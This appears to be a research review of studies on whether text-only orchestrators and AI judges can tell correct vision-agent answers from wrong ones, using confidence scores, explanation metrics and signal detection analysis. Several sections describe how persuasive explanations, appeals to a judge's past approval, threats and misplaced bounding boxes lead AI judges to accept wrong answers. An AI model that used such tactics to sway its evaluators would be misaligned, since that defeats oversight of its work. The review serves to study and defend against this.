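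The researchers replaced one part of this text at a time and measured the effect on the confidence that followed. The most telling version compared a correct text with a copy containing one error, such as a wrong colour, an arithmetic mistake or a changed answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error lowered the 4B model's confidence by 0.059 on average and the 8B model's by 0.084. Errors in the description of the image had the least effect. An agent of this kind that described orange spots as olive-brown would probably be almost as confident as if it had named the right colour.

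Expressions of doubt also had little effect on the model's confidence. The 4B model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 22.5% of its texts. In 78.5% of the cases Yang and colleagues could measure, its confidence changed by no more than 0.02 between the point just before the phrase and the end of the sentence. An orchestrator may therefore receive an explanation that repeatedly expresses doubt along with a confidence of 0.9.

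Training can improve ECE and AUROC without making a model respond more to errors in the text. Calibration training lowered the 4B model's ECE from 0.432 to 0.116 and raised its AUROC from 0.537 to 0.764, but the model's average response to an error in the text fell slightly, from 0.059 to 0.053. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can become well calibrated by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking its work on the current question.

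A confidence score with an AUROC of 0.764 is useful for deciding which answers to send to a person, wherever the score comes from. It may be much less useful for choosing between two agents that disagree. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones across different questions, whereas an orchestrator has to choose between two answers to the same question. If both agents' confidence depended only on how hard the question was, both could have a good AUROC but would report about the same confidence whenever they disagreed. None of these studies measured how often the more confident of two disagreeing agents is right.

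Yang and colleagues tested small models, mostly on mathematical questions. InternVL3.5-8B gave similar results, but its language component is also a Qwen3 model, so it is hardly an independent check.

### Both sides of a debate expect to win

Some systems let the agents argue before the judge rules. This could make their confidence more informative if the agent with the weaker case became less sure. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found that debaters instead became more confident over 60 text debates on policy questions. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, privately estimated their chance of winning after each of three speeches.

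The debating models put their own chance of winning at 72.9% on average after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should add up to about 100%, but both sides finished above 75% in 61.7% of the debates. When models debated copies of themselves, their average estimate rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the prompt stated that their chance was exactly 50%, the average estimate rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

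The design explains some of the excess confidence, because each model gave its estimate after writing its own latest speech but before reading its opponent's, which gave both sides some reason to rate themselves ahead. But this imbalance was there from the opening round, when neither model had read anything from its opponent, so it doesn't explain why confidence kept rising.

Confidence in these debates meant expecting to win a policy argument that had no correct answer, which is different from being sure of what is in a picture. Still, the result is a reason for caution about systems like MedOrch, in which agents revise their answers after being told of another agent's objection. An agent's confidence may rise after such an exchange only because it has argued for its answer again.

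### Scoring an explanation

Explanations might separate right answers from wrong ones better than confidence scores do. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) collected answers and explanations from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o. The models answered 500 questions from each of three sets: A-OKVQA, VizWiz (questions that blind people asked about their own photographs) and MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU). They answered before explaining on the first two sets, but reasoned before answering on MMMU-Pro.

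The researchers gave each explanation several scores between 0 and 1, and tested each type of score by its discriminability, the mean score on right answers minus the mean score on wrong ones:

$$\text{Disc}(S) = \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{wrong}].$$

A discriminability of 0 means that explanations for right and wrong answers score equally well on that measure, on average. Three of the scores come from earlier work on text. Informativeness measures whether an explanation adds anything to the question and answer. Commonsense plausibility measures how well it fits everyday knowledge. Simulatability measures how strongly it supports the model's answer after all mentions of that answer are removed.

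He and colleagues added two scores of their own, visual fidelity and contrastiveness. Their main example is a photograph of a building with a clock. The question is what period of the day it shows, with morning, noon, afternoon and dawn as the options. The right answer is afternoon, but the VLM answers noon and explains that there is a clock on the building and that the light and shadows suggest the sun is at its peak.

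Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's visual details that a second model can confirm from the image:

1. GPT-4o reads the explanation and turns each visual detail into a question, worded so that "yes" confirms the detail. Here it might ask whether there is a clock on the building and whether the shadows suggest a sun at its peak.
2. GPT-4o then receives the image and answers each question with yes or no.
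3. The score is the number of yes answers divided by the number of questions. With a yes for the clock and a no for the shadows, it would be 0.50, which is the score the paper reports.

Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out the other options, and for multiple-choice questions it uses only text:

1. GPT-4o masks every mention of the four options in the explanation, so that the word "noon" can't give the answer away.
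2. It combines the question with each option to make four statements, such as "The photo reflects noon."
3. Another model estimates the probability that the masked explanation entails each statement, meaning that the statement follows from it. The estimates are 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning.
4. The score is the probability for the chosen answer divided by the total for all the options:

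$$S_{\text{contrast}} = \frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01 + P(\text{dawn})} \approx 0.57.$$

The reported score of 0.57 implies that the probability for dawn was close to zero. The explanation supports noon, but supports afternoon almost as well, because it mentions the clock without giving the time on it. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29. The same explanation gets 0.98, 1.00 and 0.88 on the three older scores, although the answer is wrong.

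This table shows the discriminability of each score, averaged over the three VLMs:

| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.017 | −0.009 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Commonsense plausibility | 0.031 | −0.006 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Simulatability | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| Visual fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
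| Visual fidelity × contrastiveness | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 |

Plausibility is the easiest quality for an orchestrator to judge from general knowledge, but it was almost the same for right and wrong answers. By the likelihood-ratio argument, a judge should give it almost no weight. The informativeness result is weaker evidence because the score only records whether an explanation is informative or not. Nearly any explanation adds something, so the score can't show whether right answers come with more detailed explanations.

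The other results are more encouraging for a text-only judge. On the two multiple-choice sets, contrastiveness separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as visual fidelity did, without using the image. Even simulatability nearly matched visual fidelity on average. A VLM that picks the wrong option often still describes enough of the picture for a careful reader to notice that the right option remains possible. An orchestrator could calculate contrastiveness for each agent's explanation.

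But contrastiveness doesn't test whether the details are true. If the VLM had written that the clock showed twelve, its explanation would have ruled out afternoon and scored close to 1. In the leaf dispute, agent A's mistaken report of "olive-brown spots with feathery edges" would also score very well, because it fits scab and excludes rust. Catching that error requires something like visual fidelity, which needs a model that can look at the leaf.

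The results are weakest on VizWiz, partly because its answer key omits some valid answers. An expert reviewed 20 GPT-4o answers that had high visual fidelity but were marked wrong, and found that 12 were valid. For instance, "tall buildings" counted as correct but "downtown Toronto" did not. VizWiz also has no answer options, so GPT-4o invented alternatives after receiving the image and the correct answer. An orchestrator would have neither.

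He and colleagues also compared their scores with the probability that LLaVA assigned to the first token of its answer. On A-OKVQA, that probability had a discriminability of 0.252 and an ECE of 0.046. On the harder MMMU-Pro, its discriminability fell to 0.055, which could be due to chance, and its ECE rose to 0.356. The product of the two explanation scores had a discriminability of 0.320 on A-OKVQA and 0.090 on MMMU-Pro. Like the results from dark photographs, these results suggest that token probabilities work best where the model makes few mistakes.

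Discriminability, like AUROC, compares answers to different questions. He and colleagues did not test whether, when two agents' explanations conflict, the agent with the better-scoring explanation is usually right.

### Comparing where the agents looked

A text-only orchestrator can't check the boxes that some agents put around their visual evidence, but it can check whether two agents' boxes mark the same place.

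*Seeing Before Agreeing* includes a small test of whether matching boxes signal a right answer, using three VLMs and 300 questions about pictures. When all three gave the same answer and their boxes lined up, the answer was right in 92 of 107 cases, or 86%. When they agreed but their boxes did not line up, it was right in 66 of 85, or 78%. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. When the answers differed, accuracy was 53%.

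Matching boxes may thus make a shared answer a little more trustworthy. When the agents disagreed, the boxes could not help show which answer was right, because they failed to match in all 108 cases.

### What people can tell without the image

He and colleagues also recruited people to judge answers without the image, which put them in much the same position as an orchestrator. Each participant read an A-OKVQA question, LLaVA's answer and its explanation, and then marked the answer as correct or incorrect, or chose "unsure". LLaVA had got exactly half of the 100 questions wrong. Thirty people took part in each version of the test and made 300 judgments in total. Some versions also showed a score next to the explanation:

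| Score shown | Accuracy, leaving out "unsure" | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

When people had only the explanation to judge by, they accepted most of the wrong answers. The published figures imply that they also accepted 79% of the right ones, so an answer they accepted was not much more likely to be right than one picked at random. Showing them the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced the share of wrong answers they accepted by 15.4 points.

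The drop in accepted wrong answers overstates what the product score contributed, because a random number produced a drop about two thirds as large, 10 points. The random number seems to have made people more suspicious in general, since they also rejected more right answers and their accuracy barely changed. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the product score helped, because the random number didn't produce one.

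A follow-up study showed participants the answer first, then the explanation, and then a score. Across its seven A-OKVQA versions, people were unsure about 71% of the answers before they read the explanation and 24% afterwards. Among the answers they did judge, their accuracy was 59% before and 61% after. The explanations had some use because they led people to judge many more answers with about the same accuracy, but about four in ten of those judgments were wrong.

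These results show how much educated readers can learn from such explanations without the image, but a language model may perform differently. It may have more specialist knowledge than the participants, and different features of the text may sway it. It can also carry out a procedure like the contrastiveness calculation for every explanation, which few people would do unprompted. Unlike an orchestrator, the participants judged one answer at a time and never had to choose between two. The explanations came from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model from 2023, and newer models may write more convincing explanations for their mistakes.

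### Whether an explanation is enough to answer the question

Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, gave a language model a question and a VLM's step-by-step reasoning, but not the image, and had it answer from the reasoning alone. Five people did the same task on 250 questions from five benchmarks.

The language model gave the same answer as the VLM 94.3% of the time and was right on 76.4% of the questions, compared with 75.9% for the VLM. The reasoning therefore reliably led the language model to the VLM's answer, whether or not that answer was right. When the language model disagreed with the VLM, it corrected about as many errors as it introduced. The people agreed with the VLM less often, 86.2% of the time, but were right on only 69.5% of the questions, so their disagreements introduced more errors than they corrected.

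Sammani and colleagues take the close match as a sign that the reasoning contains enough information to answer the question. It could also mean that the reasoning often states its conclusion and the language model copies it. To prevent this, He and colleagues masked the answer options, but the instructions for this test don't mention masking. They also told the model to rely only on the text, so the test couldn't show whether the model could spot a mistake.

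The result suggests that an orchestrator can't rely on an explanation's completeness as a sign that it is correct. If two agents disagree and each writes reasoning of this kind, a reader who followed either explanation would usually reach that agent's answer.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily mean the agent looked more closely, either. Sammani and colleagues removed the image from VLMs' memory at different points while the models were writing. Removing it early lowered accuracy, but removing it after about 200 tokens made almost no difference. By then, the models were working mainly from what they had already written.

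Reasoning at length can worsen answers to simple questions about what is visible. Asking InternVL3.5-8B to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 64.2% to 54.6% on RealWorldQA, a set of mostly spatial questions about photographs. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 73.6% with or without step-by-step reasoning. A builder who asks for the explanation first, so that it can influence the answer, may therefore lose accuracy with some models on the kind of question that a text-only orchestrator can't check.

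## What happens to a verdict when only the explanation changes

The apple-leaf trial did not isolate the effect of the explanations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the explanation while keeping the image, question and answer the same. On average, their judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when a coherent explanation came with them, an effect the researchers call plausibility capture. All the judges in the main experiment received the image, so any of them could have checked the explanation against it.

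### How the experiment works

The benchmark, JUPE, has 250 questions about pictures. The 180 in its main set cover medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 of the 180 right and 96 wrong. A judge then received the image, the question and GPT-5.4 mini's answer, without an answer key, and chose one of four verdicts: definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. Cai and colleagues count the two "incorrect" verdicts as rejecting the answer and the other two as accepting it.

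Each judge ruled on the same answer several times, with a different text attached each time. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the supporting explanations, each 80 to 100 words long. The table gives averages over 14 judges, of which six are commercial models and eight are open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

| Text attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
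| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain: a justification written after the answer | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought: the reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive: that reasoning rewritten with one of 41 techniques | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty: general phrases that would fit any picture | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched: reasoning about another question in the same field | 74.5% | 54.0% |

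The rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 points with plain explanations, 13.8 with chains of thought and 12.5 with deliberate persuasion. Of the wrong answers that a judge called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted 36–39% when a supporting explanation was added, and called 23% "definitely correct". With the empty text it accepted 10% of them, so chance variation between runs explains only a small part of the change.

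The size of a technique's effect did not correlate with how much rhetoric it added to the text, as rated by three language models. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 15 points, and dense factual detail, the least rhetorical, lowered it by about 14. Filtering out pushy language is therefore not enough to protect a judge.

The judges became more accepting only when the text supported the particular answer, as vision agents' explanations normally do. The empty explanations made them slightly stricter, and the mismatched ones led them to reject more than half of the right answers.

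The other 70 questions were easy, and the judges answered 93% of them correctly on average when asked directly. Cai and colleagues paired each question with a deliberately wrong answer. The judges rejected 84% of these answers when they stood alone and 77% when they came with a persuasive explanation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all 70 questions correctly when asked directly, but its rejection rate fell by 6 points when the explanations were added.

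The effect was almost as large when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the plain explanations, so it doesn't depend on GPT-5.4 mini's way of writing. On a separate set of everyday photographs, with explanations by Grok 4.6, 12 of the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain one. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer lowered the rate further, to 50.3%, even though the box marked the wrong object. Boxes like those in *Seeing Before Agreeing* may therefore make a mistaken report more convincing, even to a judge that can see what is inside them.

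### Separating discrimination from leniency

A judge may reject fewer wrong answers because it has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because it has become more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each answer seems correct to the judge to some degree, and that right answers seem more correct on average than wrong ones. The judge accepts an answer when its apparent correctness is above a threshold.

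Let $R_w$ be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $R_r$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The two measures are

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(R_w) + z(R_r)],$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the averages for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a judge that can't tell them apart. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a lower value means a more lenient judge.

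Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the open judges, shows how this works:

| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, $R_w$ | 40.6% | 17.7% |
| $z(R_w)$ | −0.238 | −0.927 |
| Right answers rejected, $R_r$ | 20.7% | 4.8% |
| $z(R_r)$ | −0.817 | −1.665 |
| $d'$ | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| $c$ | −0.53 | −1.30 |

The judge became much more lenient, with $c$ falling by 0.77, while its ability to tell right from wrong improved only slightly, if at all. Across all 14 judges, the supporting explanations lowered $c$ by between 0.39 and 0.45 on average. The average change in $d'$ was between +0.04 and +0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment rules out a large average benefit for these judges, but the margins of error allow a modest change in either direction, so explanations may still carry some information about correctness.

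### Why accuracy hardly falls

Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. With a plain explanation, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers but also about 9 more of the 84 right ones, a net loss of about 3 correct verdicts in 180.

Gemma 3-27B's accuracy even rose by 1.7 points with plain explanations, because it accepted 13 more right answers and only 10 more wrong ones. A builder who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped, but the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 59% to 70%.

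The judges' acceptance was also weak evidence that an answer was right. Based on the average rates, 54% of the answers they accepted without an explanation were right, as were 52% of those they accepted with a plain explanation, compared with 47% of all answers in the set.

### Two judges that resisted

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when an explanation came with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with one, depending on the type of explanation. The empty text had much the same effect on its criterion, so the content of the explanations seems to have made little difference. Its rejection rate for wrong answers also changed little on the everyday photographs, from 92.5% without an explanation to 90.8% with a plain one.

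GPT-5.6 Luna is a less convincing exception. It rejected as much as 39.3% of wrong answers, up from 28.1%, and its $d'$ rose by 0.22 to 0.50. But $d'$ also rose by 0.29 with the empty text, which contains nothing to learn from. On the everyday photographs, plain explanations made Luna reject fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Judges that were better at the task weren't always more resistant. Gemini 3 Flash answered 73.9% of the main questions correctly by itself, the best score of any judge, but its rejection of wrong answers fell from 40.6% to about 30% with chains of thought or persuasion. On average, the open judges lost about 20 points and the four susceptible commercial ones lost between 4 and 13. Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges at the lowest reasoning setting available, so the same models might be more resistant at a higher setting.

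When six of the open judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, plain explanations still raised their average rating of wrong answers by 11.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.1 when they gave one directly. Presentation mattered more than reasoning, as merging the explanation and the answer into a single response increased the effect to 22.7 points.

### The blank-image test

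Cai and colleagues also gave 11 of the judges a blank picture instead of the real one. This part of the study comes closest to a text-only orchestrator's situation.

| Explanation | Wrong rejected, real image | Right rejected, real image | Wrong rejected, blank image | Right rejected, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 25.9% | 59.9% | 54.3% |
| Plain | 25.7% | 12.8% | 37.1% | 29.6% |
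| Chain of thought | 25.0% | 11.0% | 34.4% | 26.0% |

The judges still used the real image when they had an explanation to read. Their $d'$ was lower with the blank picture than with the real one in 40 of 44 comparisons. The explanations also swayed the judges more when there was nothing to check them against. Plain explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 22.8 points with a blank picture and 16.9 with the real one.

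With the blank picture, the gap between the two rejection rates was 5.6 points without an explanation, 7.5 with a plain one and 8.4 with a chain of thought. So the explanations may have given the judges a little information about which answers were right, but far less than the image did.

The averages hide large differences between judges. With a blank image, Qwen3-VL-32B rejected more than 80% of wrong answers whether or not it had a plain explanation, while InternVL3.5-8B's rejection rate fell from 43.8% without one to 11.5% with one. Every judge was instructed to base its verdict on the image, so a blank image was itself a reason to reject. An orchestrator designed to receive only written reports would not have that reason, so it might be more lenient even without an explanation.

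### Instructions to be careful

A simple defence is to warn the judge. Cai and colleagues gave 10 judges persuasive explanations and tried adding five different sentences to their instructions, one at a time. Without explanations, these judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers.

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
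| Work out your own answer before checking this one | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation before judging | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The instruction to be conservative worked best, recovering on average 6 of the 15.8 points lost. Most of that gain came from two judges, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, which each gained about 22 points. The other eight gained 2 points on average.

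The conservative instruction also made the judges reject more right answers. Calculated from the average rates, $d'$ was about 0.52 without the instruction and 0.55 with it, so the instruction mostly moved the threshold back up. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a similar pattern in decisions about which requests to refuse. A higher threshold is useful for a judge that approves or rejects single answers, but it doesn't help an orchestrator choose between two answers when it applies equally to both.

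Having the judge work out its own answer first also helped a little, but a judge that can't see the image can do this only when general knowledge or the agents' descriptions provide enough information.

### From rating one answer to choosing between two

In JUPE's main experiment, the judges could see the image and rated one answer at a time, whereas an orchestrator cannot see the image and compares several answers. The blank-image test addresses only the first difference.

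When both agents explain themselves, a shift towards acceptance could cancel out. Suppose the judge picks whichever answer seems more correct, and one of the two is right. Let the explanations add $k_R$ to the apparent correctness of the right answer and $k_W$ to that of the wrong one. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, including independent errors in judging the two answers, the chance of a correct choice is

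$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d' + k_R - k_W}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of $z$. If $k_R$ and $k_W$ are equal, they disappear from the formula. A judge with Qwen3-VL-8B's $d'$ of 0.58 would then choose correctly about 66% of the time, however lenient the explanations made it.

If only one agent gives an explanation, the shift doesn't cancel out. With a boost of 0.77, equal to its change in $c$, that judge would choose correctly 83% of the time when only the right agent explains itself and 45% when only the wrong one does. The same problem arises to a lesser degree whenever one explanation is more convincing than the other. A blind judge is easier to mislead this way. The average rejection rates with a blank picture and no explanation correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.14, so an advantage of 0.2 for the wrong agent's explanation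 would bring the judge below 50%.

Plausibility capture therefore applies most directly to systems where an orchestrator approves or rejects one agent's report, or where only some agents explain their answers. It also applies when the agents agree on a wrong answer, since two supporting explanations give the orchestrator even less reason to object. When two agents disagree and both explain their answers, what matters is how much the boosts from their explanations differ, which JUPE didn't test.

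Other studies suggest that hearing both sides does affect the verdict. Adhikari and Lapata's weaker experts misled the judge less often when they faced an opponent. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on legal arguments, reports that persuasion differed significantly between two-party and three-party settings.

### Text-only judges facing two claims

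Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested a judge that reads two conflicting claims without an image or any other source. They took the questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. They gave one agent the true answer to explain neutrally and the other a false answer to defend forcefully, without admitting doubt. The judge read both in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The same model played all three roles in each trial, and the five models tested had between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

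The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge chooses the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each verdict by the judge's confidence, $c_i$ (not the criterion $c$ above):

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[\text{judge } i \text{ wrong}]\, c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

The sum runs over the questions, and the indicator is 1 when the judge picks the false answer. The confidence is the judge's rating, scaled to a maximum of 1, multiplied by the probability the model assigns to the answer it picks. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.736. If a judge is wrong on 2 of 10 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and right on the other 8 with a confidence of 0.6, its override rate is 20%, but its weighted rate is 27% because it is more confident when it is wrong.

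Agarwal and Khanna varied the length limit for both arguments from 30 to 300 words. For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest at 90 to 120 words. Above 120 words, Mistral 7B made more confident errors again, while Phi-4 14B's rate stayed low. They suggest that very short arguments contain too little to distinguish truth from confident falsehood, and that very long ones overwhelm the judge with rhetoric. The apple-leaf agents wrote about one sentence each, far less than 90 words.

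The experiment can't show how often persuasion changed a verdict, because the judge never chose between the two answers without their arguments. A small model that already believed sharks are immune to cancer would count as persuaded. The two sides also had different instructions, because only the false side was told to persuade. Two vision agents in a real dispute have the same instructions, and usually neither knows its answer is wrong. A judge may also know about sharks from its training, but it can't know the colour of the spots on a particular leaf that way.

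In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 text models score faulty solutions to mathematical problems from 0 to 5, with and without added sentences that had no bearing on the mathematics, such as flattery, appeals for pity, and claims that an expert had checked the work. The most effective addition was a statement that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. It raised scores by up to 8%, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. GPT-4o was harder to influence, and it lowered its scores when told that most people agreed with the solution. Larger models were not reliably harder to influence than smaller ones.

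Their two-answer test bears more directly on an orchestrator. Qwen 2.5 14B compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, twice, with the order reversed the second time:

| | Solution A preferred | Solution B preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 36.0% | 41.0% | 23.0% |
| Appeal to past approval added to A | 42.0% | 40.5% | 17.5% |

A one-sided appeal gave solution A six more wins per hundred, while B lost only half a win, so nearly all of the net change came from ties. Persuasion may therefore matter most when the judge has no clear preference, which is likely to be common for a judge that can't see the evidence.

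Telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion helped only partly. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make matters worse, because the judge worked the persuasive sentences into its own justification. In JUPE, however, step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced the effect of explanations, so whether it helps probably depends on the judge and what it reads.

### Longer reasoning from weaker and stronger writers

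*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) provides the best evidence that explanations by different writers affect the same judge differently. Text-only judges ruled on single answers to factual and mathematical questions, with and without the reasoning behind them. They were to accept an answer only if they were sure it was correct, and they gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

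The small model Qwen3-8B correctly answered only 23.2% of 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. The table converts the published figures into shares of the wrong and right answers, and adds $d'$ calculated from them. Each cell gives the figure without the reasoning, then with it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
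| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that weak judges are easily swayed, while strong ones can sometimes use the reasoning as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could gain accuracy on this set just by rejecting more. None of the four judges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by $d'$. Claude and DeepSeek became much stricter, and Qwen became much more lenient.

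*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) suggests that reading more reasoning might make a judge stricter because each added step is another statement the judge may be unable to verify, and so another reason for doubt. If so, an agent that explained itself at length could lose a dispute to one that wrote a single sentence.

The strong judges were much less cautious when a better writer supplied the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the same kind of questions correctly. Without its reasoning, GPT-4o accepted 17% of its wrong answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 12%. With the reasoning, GPT-4o accepted 87% and Claude accepted 63%. Claude's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 55.8%.

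The same judge became stricter after reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning and more lenient after reading DeepSeek's. The two models' answers differed as well as their reasoning, and Claude never had to choose between the models. But effects this different would be unlikely to cancel out in a dispute, so an orchestrator could end up favouring the vision agent that writes better, even if another sees more accurately.

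Small flaws in the writing can also change the verdict. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 39.2% when the sentences came at the end, and 18.4% when they came at the beginning.

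## What judges do when the image is taken away

The judges in JUPE rated one answer at a time. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had VLMs pick the better of two answers to a question, both with and without the picture. Removing the picture made surprisingly little difference.

### The image reliance score

The pairs of answers came from two benchmarks in which people had marked the answer they preferred. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs, on tasks such as captioning photographs and reading text in pictures. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs, chosen to be difficult. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the answer people preferred. The image reliance score (IRS) is the accuracy it gains from having the image:

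$$\text{IRS} = \text{Acc}(\text{question, image, answers}) - \text{Acc}(\text{question, answers}).$$

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right on 66.45% of pairs with the image and 65.46% without it, which gives an IRS of 0.99 points. On VL-RewardBench, its accuracy fell from 61.12% to 57.92%. The table gives rounded figures for all the judges, with each IRS calculated before rounding.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with → without image | IRS | VL-RewardBench, with → without image | IRS |
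|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% → 65.5% | 1.0 | 61.1% → 57.9% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% → 64.9% | 2.0 | 56.3% → 53.7% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% → 62.5% | 2.8 | 59.5% → 55.4% | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4% → 65.5% | −0.1 | 56.0% → 54.1% | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 59.0% → 60.0% | −1.0 | 48.8% → 46.3% | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 56.2% → 53.3% | 2.9 | 44.8% → 42.6% | 2.1 |

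No judge gained more than about four points from the image, and two did slightly better without it on one benchmark. Zhao and colleagues' skin-lesion judge scored 3.7 points lower without the photograph.

### Why the image made so little difference

Zou and colleagues call an answer more informative the more explanations, facts, context or examples it adds to a minimal reply. They had GPT-4o read each pair of answers without the image and pick the more informative one, ignoring correctness. People who did the same for 100 pairs from each benchmark agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of the pairs from one and 94% from the other.

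On MLLM-as-a-Judge, people preferred the richer answer in 68% of pairs and the plainer one in the other 32%. Zou and colleagues infer that correctness decided those 32%. In one example, the question is the name of a park in a photograph of a bench. The plainer answer correctly says that the name isn't visible, while the richer one invents a name and claims that it appears on the bench. The judge chose the richer answer. When asked the question directly, the same model replied that the picture doesn't show the name.

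Informativeness bias (IB) is the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of pair:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{richer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{plainer}},$$

where the subscript names the answer that people preferred. A judge that does equally well on both kinds has a bias of zero. These are results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, with the image. The last column is the average of the first two, which is the accuracy to expect if the two kinds were equally common.

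| Judge | People preferred the richer answer | People preferred the plainer answer | IB | All pairs | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 65.3% | 55.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 59.2% | 53.9% |
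| Always choosing the richer answer | 100% | 0% | 100 | 68% | 50% |

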